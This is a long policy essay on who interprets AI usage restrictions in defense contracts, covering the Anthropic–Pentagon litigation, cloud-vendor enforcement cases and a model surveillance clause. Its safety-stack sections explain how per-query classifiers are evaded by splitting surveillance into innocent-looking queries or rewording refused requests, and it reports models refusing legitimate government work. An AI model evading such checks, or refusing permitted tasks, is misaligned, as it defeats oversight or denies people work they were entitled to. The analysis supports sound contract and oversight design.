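Secrecy does not always end a contract case. The head of the department must formally claim the state-secrets privilege after personally considering the matter, and judges can hear some classified evidence from lawyers with clearances. But the vendor is at a disadvantage because the customer decides whether to claim the privilege, and the customer knows this when it signs the contract.

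### The real-time call

A developer could avoid the courts by reserving the right to decide what a restriction means. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of trying to do this by offering exceptions through real-time calls. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael wrote in his memo that the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto."

"Veto" is a reasonable word for such an arrangement, because even a company that approved every request would have the power to refuse one. If an officer needs an exception during an attack and nobody answers the call, the officer has to break the contract or hold fire. If someone does answer, that person is outside the chain of command and may know nothing about the attack.

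But the arrangement, if Michael described it accurately, covered only two kinds of use, and the district court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department has deployed it. An officer who went ahead without calling would have put the department in breach of contract, and Anthropic might never have known. Amodei also said in his public statement of February 26 that Anthropic had never tried to limit the military's use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner."

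The court record describes one occasion when an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, raised a question about a real operation. The executive made a comment to one of the department's operational software suppliers about the use of Claude. Michael later gave this as a reason for distrusting Anthropic, and wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection before the department took any action.

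The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the restrictions, the law or Claude's reliability. No neutral party decided whether the restrictions covered the operation. The department interpreted them itself and treated the question as a sign of hostility, which gives any supplier a reason not to ask.

### The democratic case for the customer

The Pentagon's best argument for having the final say on what a restriction means is accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary, Congress funds and investigates the department, and soldiers answer to military courts. A developer's executives answer to a board and investors. If they decide what counts as surveillance, or how closely a person must supervise a strike, they set part of the country's defense policy, and voters cannot remove them. Hegseth made this argument angrily in February, writing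 that the fate of the armed forces was not for "unelected tech executives" to determine.

The argument against letting companies decide holds even for people who distrust the current administration. If one company may forbid mass surveillance, another may forbid using its model to help a particular ally, or allow its use only in wars its founder approves of. Commanders who use tools from five suppliers could face five sets of rules in the same operation. The companies would also have much less information to judge with, because they cannot see the intelligence behind the military's plans. Amodei accepted much of this, writing in his February statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions."

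The usual reply is that refusing to sell something is different from governing. A department that dislikes a restriction can reject the contract and buy elsewhere. By early May seven companies had agreed to allow any lawful use, so one company's restriction did not decide what the military could do. This reply would be weaker if only one company had a model the military needed. Hegseth seems to have thought Claude was close to being the only such model. He praised its "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to obtain it without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government.

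Accountability also requires that elected representatives know what the agency is doing. Many members of Congress did not know how the executive branch read "relevant" when they voted to renew Section 215. An agency lawyer who interprets an unpublished clause to approve a classified use is accountable to voters only very indirectly. Besides, an accountable official signed the contract, so holding the department to it does not take the decision away from its officials.

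The democratic argument seems strong against a developer that wants to approve individual uses during operations, but it is much weaker against a fixed prohibition that the department read and accepted when it could have refused. Congress could also define some of the terms, as the Senate panel's bill on "appropriate levels of human judgment" would do. That would answer the complaint about unelected executives, though the Pentagon would still decide whether a particular weapon met the definition.

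### The California ruling

Anthropic sued over what the government did after the company refused to drop its restrictions, not over what the restrictions meant. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of a "supply chain risk." Congress defined this as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She reasoned that the statute concerns covert acts, and Anthropic had argued openly for its contract terms. If stubbornness in a negotiation were enough to meet the definition, it would not limit the secretary at all.

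She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The government replied that it would have done the same if the company had refused the terms without public comment. But the restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still writing that a deal was close.

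The process was also poor. Anthropic, a domestic company, was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work, and nothing in the record showed an emergency. The department mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, a mistake the company could have corrected quickly. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Instead, Michael wrote the four-page assessment of whether Anthropic was a threat while he was negotiating the contract with the company.

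Lin struck down the designation, the presidential ban on all federal use, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order. But the ruling leaves the department "free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and it can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. § 4713. It lets an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts under them. It covers the risk that "any person," not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Challenges to these exclusions go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

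The D.C. Circuit gave an early sign of its view in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. The department reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and Anthropic challenged that decision too.

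On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a recent dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

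The majority rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on regulating AI. It also held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. The statute allows an agency to delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, in part over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* that she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

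The two courts applied different statutes, but they also drew different conclusions from much the same events. The D.C. majority treated the question about the military operation as a dispute that made Claude unreliable. Lin saw it as a comment, after which Anthropic did nothing to interfere. She also noted that in the best-documented case of a refused task, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Her account of those incidents seems fairer. But the D.C. majority was asking only whether the secretary had enough support for a judgment about risk, and a court applying that test will usually accept a cautious secretary's judgment.

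Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

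### What the rulings mean for a developer with a restriction

Under the California ruling, a developer that keeps a restriction and defends it in public can lose the contract, but the government may not use that speech as a reason to ruin the developer's other business. If this were the only ruling, keeping a restriction would cost a developer roughly the revenue from that contract.

The D.C. ruling raises the cost of retaliation in the earlier termination calculation, and that cost can easily exceed the value of the contract. An exclusion under the 2018 Act also covers other companies' products sold to the department if they contain the model. Lawyers at Blank Rome are advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic told the California court that the government's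 measures, if fully restored, could cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

The ruling also complicates the advice to back contract terms with technical controls, because Katsas relied on the restrictions built into Claude when he found that it presented a risk. A restriction that exists only in the contract gives the department less to fear but is much easier for it to ignore. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were only contractual, and the company still lost, partly because of how it trains Claude in general.

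That training may be the harder problem. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution," a set of broad principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way in effect applies a vague standard to every request, so the customer cannot predict with certainty which ones it will refuse. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by listing the tasks that the military version will decline and letting the department test the model against the list. This would favor bright-line terms, since a developer can test a model against "no more than 1,000 people" much more easily than against "no mass surveillance." The list would not help with a customer that objects to any restriction.

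Before signing, a developer should also settle how it may ask about a use. Anthropic's executive asked a software supplier, and the question reached the department secondhand. The contract could name a contact on each side and state that a question about the terms is neither an objection nor a breach. These provisions would not bind a hostile secretary, but they would make it harder to describe an ordinary question as a threat.

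### Who else could decide

Neither the customer nor the developer is a good judge of its own contract, and the courts are slow. The alternatives are an arbitrator the parties choose for each dispute and a standing panel of outsiders with security clearances.

| Who decides | Access to the facts | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's lawyers | Nearly complete | Hours | They are judging their own client |
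| The developer | Poor, unless it hosts and monitors the model | Hours | No public accountability, and the customer can retaliate |
| A board or court | Whatever the government can disclose | Years | Secrecy may end the case, and the usual remedy is money |
| An arbitrator | Good, with a clearance | Months | The agency may lack authority to agree |
| A standing cleared panel | Good, if the contract guarantees access | Days | Nobody appears to have tried it for an AUP |

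Private parties usually turn to arbitration to avoid slow courts. A 1996 law lets a federal agency agree to binding arbitration only if the agency has first issued guidance on when to use it, in consultation with the attorney general, and the agreement caps the possible award. The larger drawback is that an arbitrator brought in after the dispute begins has to get a clearance, learn the system and reconstruct what happened, probably from records that the customer selects.

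A standing panel could avoid much of this delay. Builders of tunnels and dams have used similar panels since the 1970s, when a board of three independent experts followed work on Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel. Board members visit the site regularly, so they already know the project when a disagreement arises, and they usually give a recommendation within weeks. A panel for an AI contract could read usage logs every month and answer questions before the agency tries a new use. The customer would know which uses were allowed, which would address the Pentagon's complaint about gray areas, and the developer would not need to see anything classified.

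The Pentagon already trusts outsiders with a comparable job. When a foreign company owns an American defense contractor, the department can require cleared US citizens to run the business and keep classified information from the owner. These people have a duty to the government that the owner cannot override. Members of a panel that interprets AI restrictions would need similar independence from both the AI company and the agency using its model, which is difficult if the agency grants their clearances and can withdraw them.

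The department would still object that a panel is as unelected as a technology company. The contract could meet much of that objection by letting the panel decide only whether a use breaks the contract, not whether the military may carry it out. In an emergency, the agency could go ahead and explain itself afterwards. If the panel found a breach, the developer would gain the right to suspend service without paying damages, or to withhold the next version of the model. The right to withhold the next version is more useful on a closed network, where the developer cannot switch off the agency's existing copy.

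If such a panel hears only from the agency, in secret, it may come to accept the agency's readings, as the surveillance court's judges accepted the government's reading of "relevant" for years. Someone with a security clearance would have to argue the developer's side. The panel would also need its own access to the logs, because an agency that thinks a use is plainly allowed will see no reason to ask the panel about it.

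## What happened when vendors tried to enforce their terms

Vendors sometimes act on their own reading of a restriction without waiting for a court or a panel. The best-documented cases involve cloud computing and social-media data, not language models, but those vendors' prohibitions were much like the ones in AI contracts.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company's public statements paraphrase the ban and do not define "mass." The Israeli defense ministry bought Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, on standard commercial terms, so the ban applied to it.

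In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets revealed how one military unit was using the service. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's own servers had held the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units. Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Three said the unit had also used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

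Few uses would fall more clearly under a ban on mass surveillance. Yet in May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft (2025) had already announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, but the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's servers.

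Nine days after the articles appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company's president, Smith, told employees that the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content in this type of investigation (Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The records showed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the reporting. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

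Some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters did. +972 Magazine reported that company engineers worked with the unit daily and that some had served in it. Microsoft denies that it knew about the surveillance. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an investigation into matters including a claim that the local office had not been fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

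Microsoft's reading of its terms prevailed, apparently with little contest. On September 25, 2025, it announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. The company never quite said that the ministry had broken the terms. It acted on partial evidence and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied, which put the burden of proof on the customer, much as the contractual presumption for missing logs would. The Israeli military disputed the facts rather than the wording, saying Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. Nobody seems to have argued publicly that storing a call isn't surveillance until someone listens to it, although the Pentagon's old definition of "collected" would have supported that argument.

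The unit lost the services about seven weeks after the articles appeared, and more than three years after Microsoft's engineers began working with it. The ministry kept its other Microsoft products. Globes cites estimates that Israeli defense units have since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. So the ban ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued. That might satisfy a vendor that mainly wants to avoid being involved.

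The terms gave Microsoft a reason to act, but it did so only after a leak and considerable pressure. Protesters had interrupted the chief executive's conference speech, and 60 investors had demanded a review of how the company handles misuse.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises better checks before national-security contracts, periodic reviews afterwards, and a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objects that the investigators never examined the contents of the military data. This is a real gap in the findings, but hospitals and banks would soon worry if their cloud company opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper alleged misuse.

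### Twitter and Dataminr

Twitter (2016) told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in a letter that it strictly prohibited the use of its data for surveillance. By 2020 its terms barred developers "from tracking, alerting, or monitoring sensitive events," and gave protests and rallies as examples. The 2020 wording is better than most AI clauses of 2026 because it specifies both the activity and the kind of event, and does not depend on intent.

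Dataminr, an AI company that could scan every public tweet as it appeared, sold alerts to newsrooms, businesses and police. During the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in 2020, it sent Minneapolis police a stream of alerts. One relayed a tweet that read "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale," and another gave the block where demonstrators had gathered outside a stadium. The company also kept a schedule of upcoming protests across the country, according to The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020). NDTV, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some alerts to government clients included the Twitter handles of people who had posted about protest plans.

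The Intercept obtained the Minneapolis alerts through a public records request and asked Twitter about them. Twitter already knew the product well, because it had invested in Dataminr for years and had worked with the company in 2016 on what police could buy. Unlike Microsoft, Twitter could not plausibly say that the customer's privacy had kept it from finding out.

Dataminr's spokesperson said that alerts about a blocked intersection "are news alerts, not monitoring protests or surveillance," and Twitter agreed that the product complied with its policy. Neither company would say how it defined surveillance.

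The argument that the alerts were news has some merit, since a local television station would also report a blocked intersection, and ambulance drivers need to know about it. A Dataminr manager also told staff that other companies follow what a person says over time, and that Dataminr did not. Brad Carson later found the same loophole in OpenAI's contract when he read "tracking" and "monitoring" as implying persistence. But Twitter's terms also forbade "alerting" on protests, and Dataminr's product was called First Alert. Calling the alerts news might rebut a charge of surveillance, but the ban on alerting would still apply.

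The clause failed despite its good wording because the only company that could enforce it had accepted its partner's reading. The demonstrators whose tweets went to the police had no contract to enforce. An AI developer with a large government account could be similarly tempted to agree that a doubtful use is permitted.

Because Twitter defended the product, Dataminr could keep sending protest alerts. The U.S. Marshals Service received alerts about abortion-rights demonstrations in 2022 (The Intercept, 2023), and Los Angeles police received alerts about protests against the war in Gaza (The Intercept, 2025).

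The 2016 changes seem to have lasted better. Until then, fusion centers, where federal and local agencies share intelligence, could use Dataminr to search billions of tweets, according to the ACLU. Under pressure from Twitter, Dataminr closed the fusion centers' accounts and stopped offering government customers a mapping tool. In an otherwise damning 2020 article, The Intercept acknowledged that the company might still be following some of those technical limits. Checking whether an account or a tool exists is easier than checking whether an alert amounts to surveillance.

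### Project Nimbus

Google's and Amazon's usage policies forbid customers from violating other people's legal rights or causing "serious harm." In 2021 both companies signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, known as Project Nimbus, that reportedly overrides those policies. The same three outlets reported this in an October 2025 investigation, republished by The Wire, based on leaked Finance Ministry documents that include a final version of the contract.

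According to that investigation, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their terms. A company that restricted it would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. The government may use any service unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology. According to an internal government memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract.

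Google has said publicly that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" (The Intercept, 2024). That could be literally true, because the policies are reportedly a special set that Google and Israel adjusted for the deal. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The Finance Ministry said only that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" and that the terms are confidential.

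Israeli security sources told the reporters that the army uses the Nimbus infrastructure extensively, and intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move its archive of calls from Microsoft to Amazon. It is hard for an outsider to judge whether any of this breaches Amazon's policy, and it may be hard for Amazon too, since the company says it has no "visibility into their workloads."

If the leaked terms are accurate, they already settle any dispute over interpretation in the government's favor, and Google and Amazon would have no right to stop a use even if they concluded that it caused serious harm. Neither company is known to have tried to stop one.

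The officials who drafted the contract feared that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, would lead a vendor to cut off service, as Microsoft later did. That is a sensible fear for any government that keeps its records on a foreign company's computers. The winning companies reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the terms. Microsoft could act in 2025 partly because it had lost that competition, and the customer then moved the work to the winners. The Pentagon also had other suppliers to choose from when Anthropic refused "all lawful uses."

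### Breaches that nobody finds

Reporters uncovered the Azure archive through leaks and the Minneapolis alerts through a public records law. Breaches that nobody discloses leave no public record, and neither do plans that customers drop after reading the terms. These cases therefore don't show how often customers break usage policies or how often the policies restrain them.

The cases are better evidence that a clean review is a weak sign of compliance. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and found nothing wrong, then a few months later found enough evidence to suspend service. A developer that sees less than Microsoft did should put even less weight on finding no evidence of misuse.

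Abuse would probably be harder to discover in a classified American deployment. The Azure story drew on the leaked documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. An OpenAI employee concedes in a personal blog post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect, and notes that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden.

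### What Anthropic could see

Microsoft could at least measure how much storage its customer used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had only a contractual limit on military use and no direct view of what the military did with Claude. The safeguard that scored prompts for risk could not block anything. Anthropic's only role in deployment was to supply the model, which the department and outside cloud providers then tested. A deployed model does not change, so Anthropic could alter its behavior only by training a replacement, which would go through the same tests.

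Some commentators had described much stronger controls. In March 2026 thezvi wrote that the military version of Claude had classifiers that could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Thezvi said it was unclear how much of this the contract guaranteed.

The court's account deserves more weight because it rests on evidence the government did not dispute. Anthropic had a motive to play down its control over Claude, since the government claimed the company could sabotage Claude during an operation. But the government had good reason to produce proof of that control, and it backed away from the claim instead.

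Part of the difference may come from trained refusals, which thezvi also mentions. A model can refuse a request on a network its developer cannot see, but the developer wouldn't know that the model had refused, or that the analyst had reworded the request and got an answer.

### What a safety stack adds

OpenAI intends to keep much more control. It plans to run its model in the cloud behind classifiers it can update, which it says will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also plans to have engineers with security clearances help the government use the system and cleared safety researchers help improve it.

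The main advantage of a classifier is that the developer applies its own reading of the terms first. If a department's analyst asks for the home addresses of everyone at a political meeting and a classifier blocks the request, the department has to persuade OpenAI, change the request or bring a claim. If the restriction exists only in the contract, the analyst gets the list, and OpenAI has to discover the use and prove it. A classifier can also stop one bad query and leave the rest of the service running, whereas terminating the contract over that query would be drastic.

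It is still unclear whether OpenAI may block a use that the department considers lawful. Thezvi reported that, according to several sources, OpenAI believed the department would respect any refusal by OpenAI's safety stack. Others doubted that OpenAI would be allowed to refuse, or that refusals could stop the department. The published clause permits all lawful purposes "consistent with" both "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols." OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are such a protocol, and the department could reply that a needless refusal conflicts with an operational requirement. OpenAI's position is stronger on domestic surveillance, which the March amendment expressly restricts.

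Altman's account was hard to follow. According to thezvi, he said it was not OpenAI's place to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the department thought of their legality. In practice, OpenAI can't avoid interpretation if it runs the classifiers, because someone has to interpret the contract to choose examples of "monitoring" to train them on.

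The cleared engineers may help less than expected, because an engineer who sees a troubling query on a classified network may not be free to describe it to executives who lack clearance. Microsoft's experience suggests that information can fail to pass between local staff and headquarters, and its follow-up plans include reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. A contract should name someone at the developer who has the clearance to hear such a report and the authority to act on it.

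### Innocent queries

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss surveillance spread over several requests. The analyst could first ask which phones were near an address on Tuesday evening, then where 40 phones usually are overnight, and then which other phones are often close by. Each question could come from a bombing investigation, but together the answers produce the list from the political meeting.

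The OpenAI employee's post describes a tax agency that is staffed by AI agents and led by people who order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might do an honest audit with no way of knowing why the agency picked that taxpayer, whereas a human auditor who reads the news may notice that the targets are the leaders' enemies.

A partial answer from the same post is that a safety stack doesn't have to be perfect to prevent *mass* surveillance. The customer described earlier profiles a million people by running 1,002 queries on 999 people each. If a classifier had only a 1% chance of catching each query, independent of the others, the customer would run all 1,002 undetected about once in 24,000 attempts.

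But the chances would not be independent. A script sends the same query with different names, so wording that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it every time. The developer would do better to look for patterns across queries, which requires keeping logs and connecting them over weeks. An agency may object to a private company holding a record of everything its analysts asked about, and the objection would be reasonable, because the record would be very valuable to foreign spies.

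The volume of use is easier to monitor. Microsoft's investigators made some progress using storage figures and other business records, without reading any files. An AI developer could also notice that one office had processed fifty times more data than usual and ask why. The cause might be surveillance or a backlog of foreign newspapers, so a usage figure can be reason enough to question a customer but is seldom enough to accuse them of a violation.

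### Unexpected refusals

Stricter classifiers catch more misuse but also block more legitimate work. If a department sends 50,000 proper requests a day and a classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand, 50 of them fail every day. Customers have good reason to object, particularly if they cannot predict which requests will fail. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers repeatedly brought up requests that Claude had refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

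A developer could automatically block only requests that break a clear limit, such as a cap on the number of people in a query, and send doubtful ones to a reviewer with a security clearance while the work continues. This would let some misuse through, but an analyst in an emergency wouldn't be blocked because a classifier misapplied an ambiguous term like "monitoring".

A customer may also object to the controls, even if they work well. In the California case, the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during an operation failed largely because the company had no access to the deployed model. A developer that can update classifiers and block requests from its own cloud could not offer the same defense. It could instead argue that the department knew about the controls when it signed, which is a good reason to describe them in some detail in the contract.

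## Two prohibitions redrafted against a hostile reading

Suppose a vendor's first draft reads, "The model may not be used for mass domestic surveillance." The drafter can improve this sentence by asking how the customer's lawyer would get around it, rewording it to block that argument, and repeating the process. The test case is an agency that buys a year of phone-location records for a city and asks the model who attended a political meeting, where they live and whom they see most often.

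Several senators introduced bills on the same problem in 2026, and the full text of those bills is public, unlike that of the AI contracts. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. Three more bills followed in June: Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. All four concern the Defense Department.

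The Coons-Reed bill has come closest to passing, because the Senate Armed Services Committee based part of its annual defense bill on it. But a July vote to open debate on the defense bill failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). As of mid-October, the House had passed its own version, while the Senate still had only the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

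### Replacing "surveillance" with a list of operations

The customer's best reply to the original sentence is that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance. The vendor can avoid this argument by dropping the noun and listing what the customer may not do with the data:

> The customer shall not use the model to identify people in the United States, find out where they live or go, map whom they know, or score them.

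Gillibrand's bill takes this approach further than the others. It lists eight things the department might do with information, from acquiring it to disseminating it, and forbids using AI to do any of them for six purposes, such as linking a person's records across datasets or assigning a risk score. It also defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using "data over time" to infer someone's habits, movements or associations. Because this definition depends on the period the data covers, not on how often the analyst queries it, it answers Brad Carson's argument that a one-time query is not "tracking."

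Slotkin's bill and the Coons-Reed bill use "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" without defining those terms. Carson's argument would still work against "monitoring" and "tracking," but "profiling" would probably cover a list of home addresses and close contacts.

But Gillibrand's bill protects only a "United States person," as FISA defines the term, who is located in the country. That leaves out the foreign student in Ohio and an American on a week's vacation in Mexico. The vendor's draft can instead protect anyone who lives or is in the United States.

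### Purpose and the source of the data

The lawyer could next say that the agency was investigating a foreign group and never meant to identify Americans. Schiff's bill would defeat this argument by covering any use with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of, for example, inferring where someone in the United States has been. But liability for outcomes alone would punish honest users whose results happen to include Americans' names. The draft can apply regardless of purpose but excuse a customer that had no reason to expect the result and that promptly stops, deletes the results and reports them. A customer that expects such results would not be excused, even if they are incidental to its purpose.

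Gillibrand's bill mentions purchased, hacked and leaked data, but it forbids using AI to analyze such data only when the analysis is "for the primary purpose of circumventing" other legal protections. An agency could answer that its primary purpose was to find terrorists and that avoiding a warrant was just convenient. Slotkin's phrase, "regardless of the origin of the data used," is shorter and much harder to evade. The vendor can use the same idea and also mention purchased and incidentally collected data, so that nobody can claim to have overlooked them.

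The lawyer might add that the records contain advertising IDs rather than names. OpenAI's March amendment covers "personal or identifiable information," but the published text does not define the phrase. Critics asked the company to define it, along with "surveillance," "tracking," "monitoring" and "intentional," and to replace "the Department understands" with a plain prohibition. A vendor could borrow the definition that Schiff's bill uses for its ban on buying personal data. It covers data "reasonably linkable" to a person or a device, including anonymized data that someone could link by combining it with other data.

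Schiff's bill also shows that a mistake elsewhere in the text can undo good wording. It exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from several sections, including the one containing the surveillance ban. An AI agent that searches location records is arguably such a system, so the exception could cancel the ban. The Coons-Reed bill has the same exception but does not apply it to its surveillance ban. A vendor should check every exception against every prohibition before signing, particularly after late changes.

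### Counting people

The draft no longer contains the word "mass," so it forbids identifying even one person. Gillibrand's bill also sets no threshold. This prevents arguments about how many people count as "mass," but such a ban needs broad exceptions. One exception in her bill allows the department to use AI to identify a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to its personnel, facilities or activities. A lawyer could argue that a planned blockade of a recruiting office is such a threat, and that the department may therefore use AI to investigate the organizers.

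A vendor that mainly fears mass surveillance can set a limit of 1,000 people in any 30 days. The customer has several ways to keep its count low:

- It could say that the answer named only 40 people. The draft should count everyone whose records the model searched.
- It could filter the city's records with ordinary software and give the model only the 40 phones that were at the meeting. The draft should also count people whose records another tool searched to prepare the model's input.
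- It could split its queries, claim a separate limit for each office or run software that the model wrote. The draft should add together all queries by all of the customer's offices and contractors, and cover the model's output, including software.

### Lawful uses

The agency's lawyer could now concede that the query falls within the wording but argue that the law allows it. This argument works if the restriction contains a phrase such as "consistent with applicable law," which can undo much of a prohibition, as the Coons-Reed bill shows. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office says the bill "prohibits the use of military AI for mass surveillance" of people in the United States. The bill's paragraph on this starts by requiring a warrant, whatever the origin of the data, but ends "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law." No law clearly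 forbids an agency to buy and analyze location records, so the exception would probably allow the query about the meeting.

The sponsors may have wanted to protect court-approved surveillance. A narrower exception would do that by allowing searches under a court order that names each person. The order should have to name each person because the surveillance court's phone-records orders covered all of a company's customers. The vendor should delete "as appropriate" and "consistent with applicable law" everywhere else in the restriction, and state that the restriction forbids lawful uses too.

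If the contract has to cite a law or policy, it should specify the version. The Coons-Reed bill cites several Pentagon directives "or successor directive," which would let the department change a requirement by replacing the directive. Schiff's bill instead refers to two Pentagon AI policies "as in effect on January 1, 2025." A vendor could add "or any later version, where stricter" to benefit from improvements. The surveillance draft avoids the problem by citing no statute.

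The restriction also has to prevail over the rest of the contract. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interprets OpenAI's contract to mean that its later limits do not automatically override its opening permission for "all lawful purposes." One sentence giving the restriction priority would settle this.

### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

The same guest post suggests asking OpenAI who determines whether a use is unlawful and what the company can do if the department disagrees. The draft below gives the decision to a standing panel of outsiders with security clearances and stops the disputed use until the panel decides. In an ordinary procurement contract, the standard disputes clause could conflict with the vendor's right to suspend service, so that right is easier to obtain in an "other transaction" agreement.

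The draft also has examples, an anti-avoidance clause and a purpose statement with only one aim. Only the panel may use the purpose statement to look past the wording.

### The finished surveillance clause

This clause is an illustration, not legal advice.

> **1. Limit.** In any 30 days, the Customer shall not use the Model, or anything the Model produces, including software, to do any of the following with Personal Records of more than 1,000 people:
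> (a) identify people, or match records about a person from different sources;
> (b) find or predict where people live, go or have been;
> (c) map whom people know, meet or communicate with;
> (d) score, rank or list people by their beliefs, associations or behavior.
>
> **2. Records.** "Personal Records" means information, whatever its source, that someone could reasonably link to a person who lives or is in the United States, or to that person's device or account. Personal Records include records that the Customer bought, found in public, received from others, or collected while interested in someone else. The Customer shall treat a person as living in the United States unless it has a specific reason to believe otherwise.
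>
> **3. Counting.** Everyone whose records the Model searches counts, whether or not the answer mentions them. So does everyone whose records another tool searched to prepare material for the Model. Each device or account counts as one person unless the Customer shows that several belong to the same person. All of the Customer's offices and contractors share one limit.
>
> **4. Knowledge.** The limit applies whatever the Customer's purpose. A Customer that exceeds it without knowing, and without reason to know, does not break this clause if it stops, deletes the results and tells the Panel within three days of finding out.
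>
> **5. Exceptions.** The limit does not apply to:
> (a) searches under a court order that names each person whose records the Customer searches;
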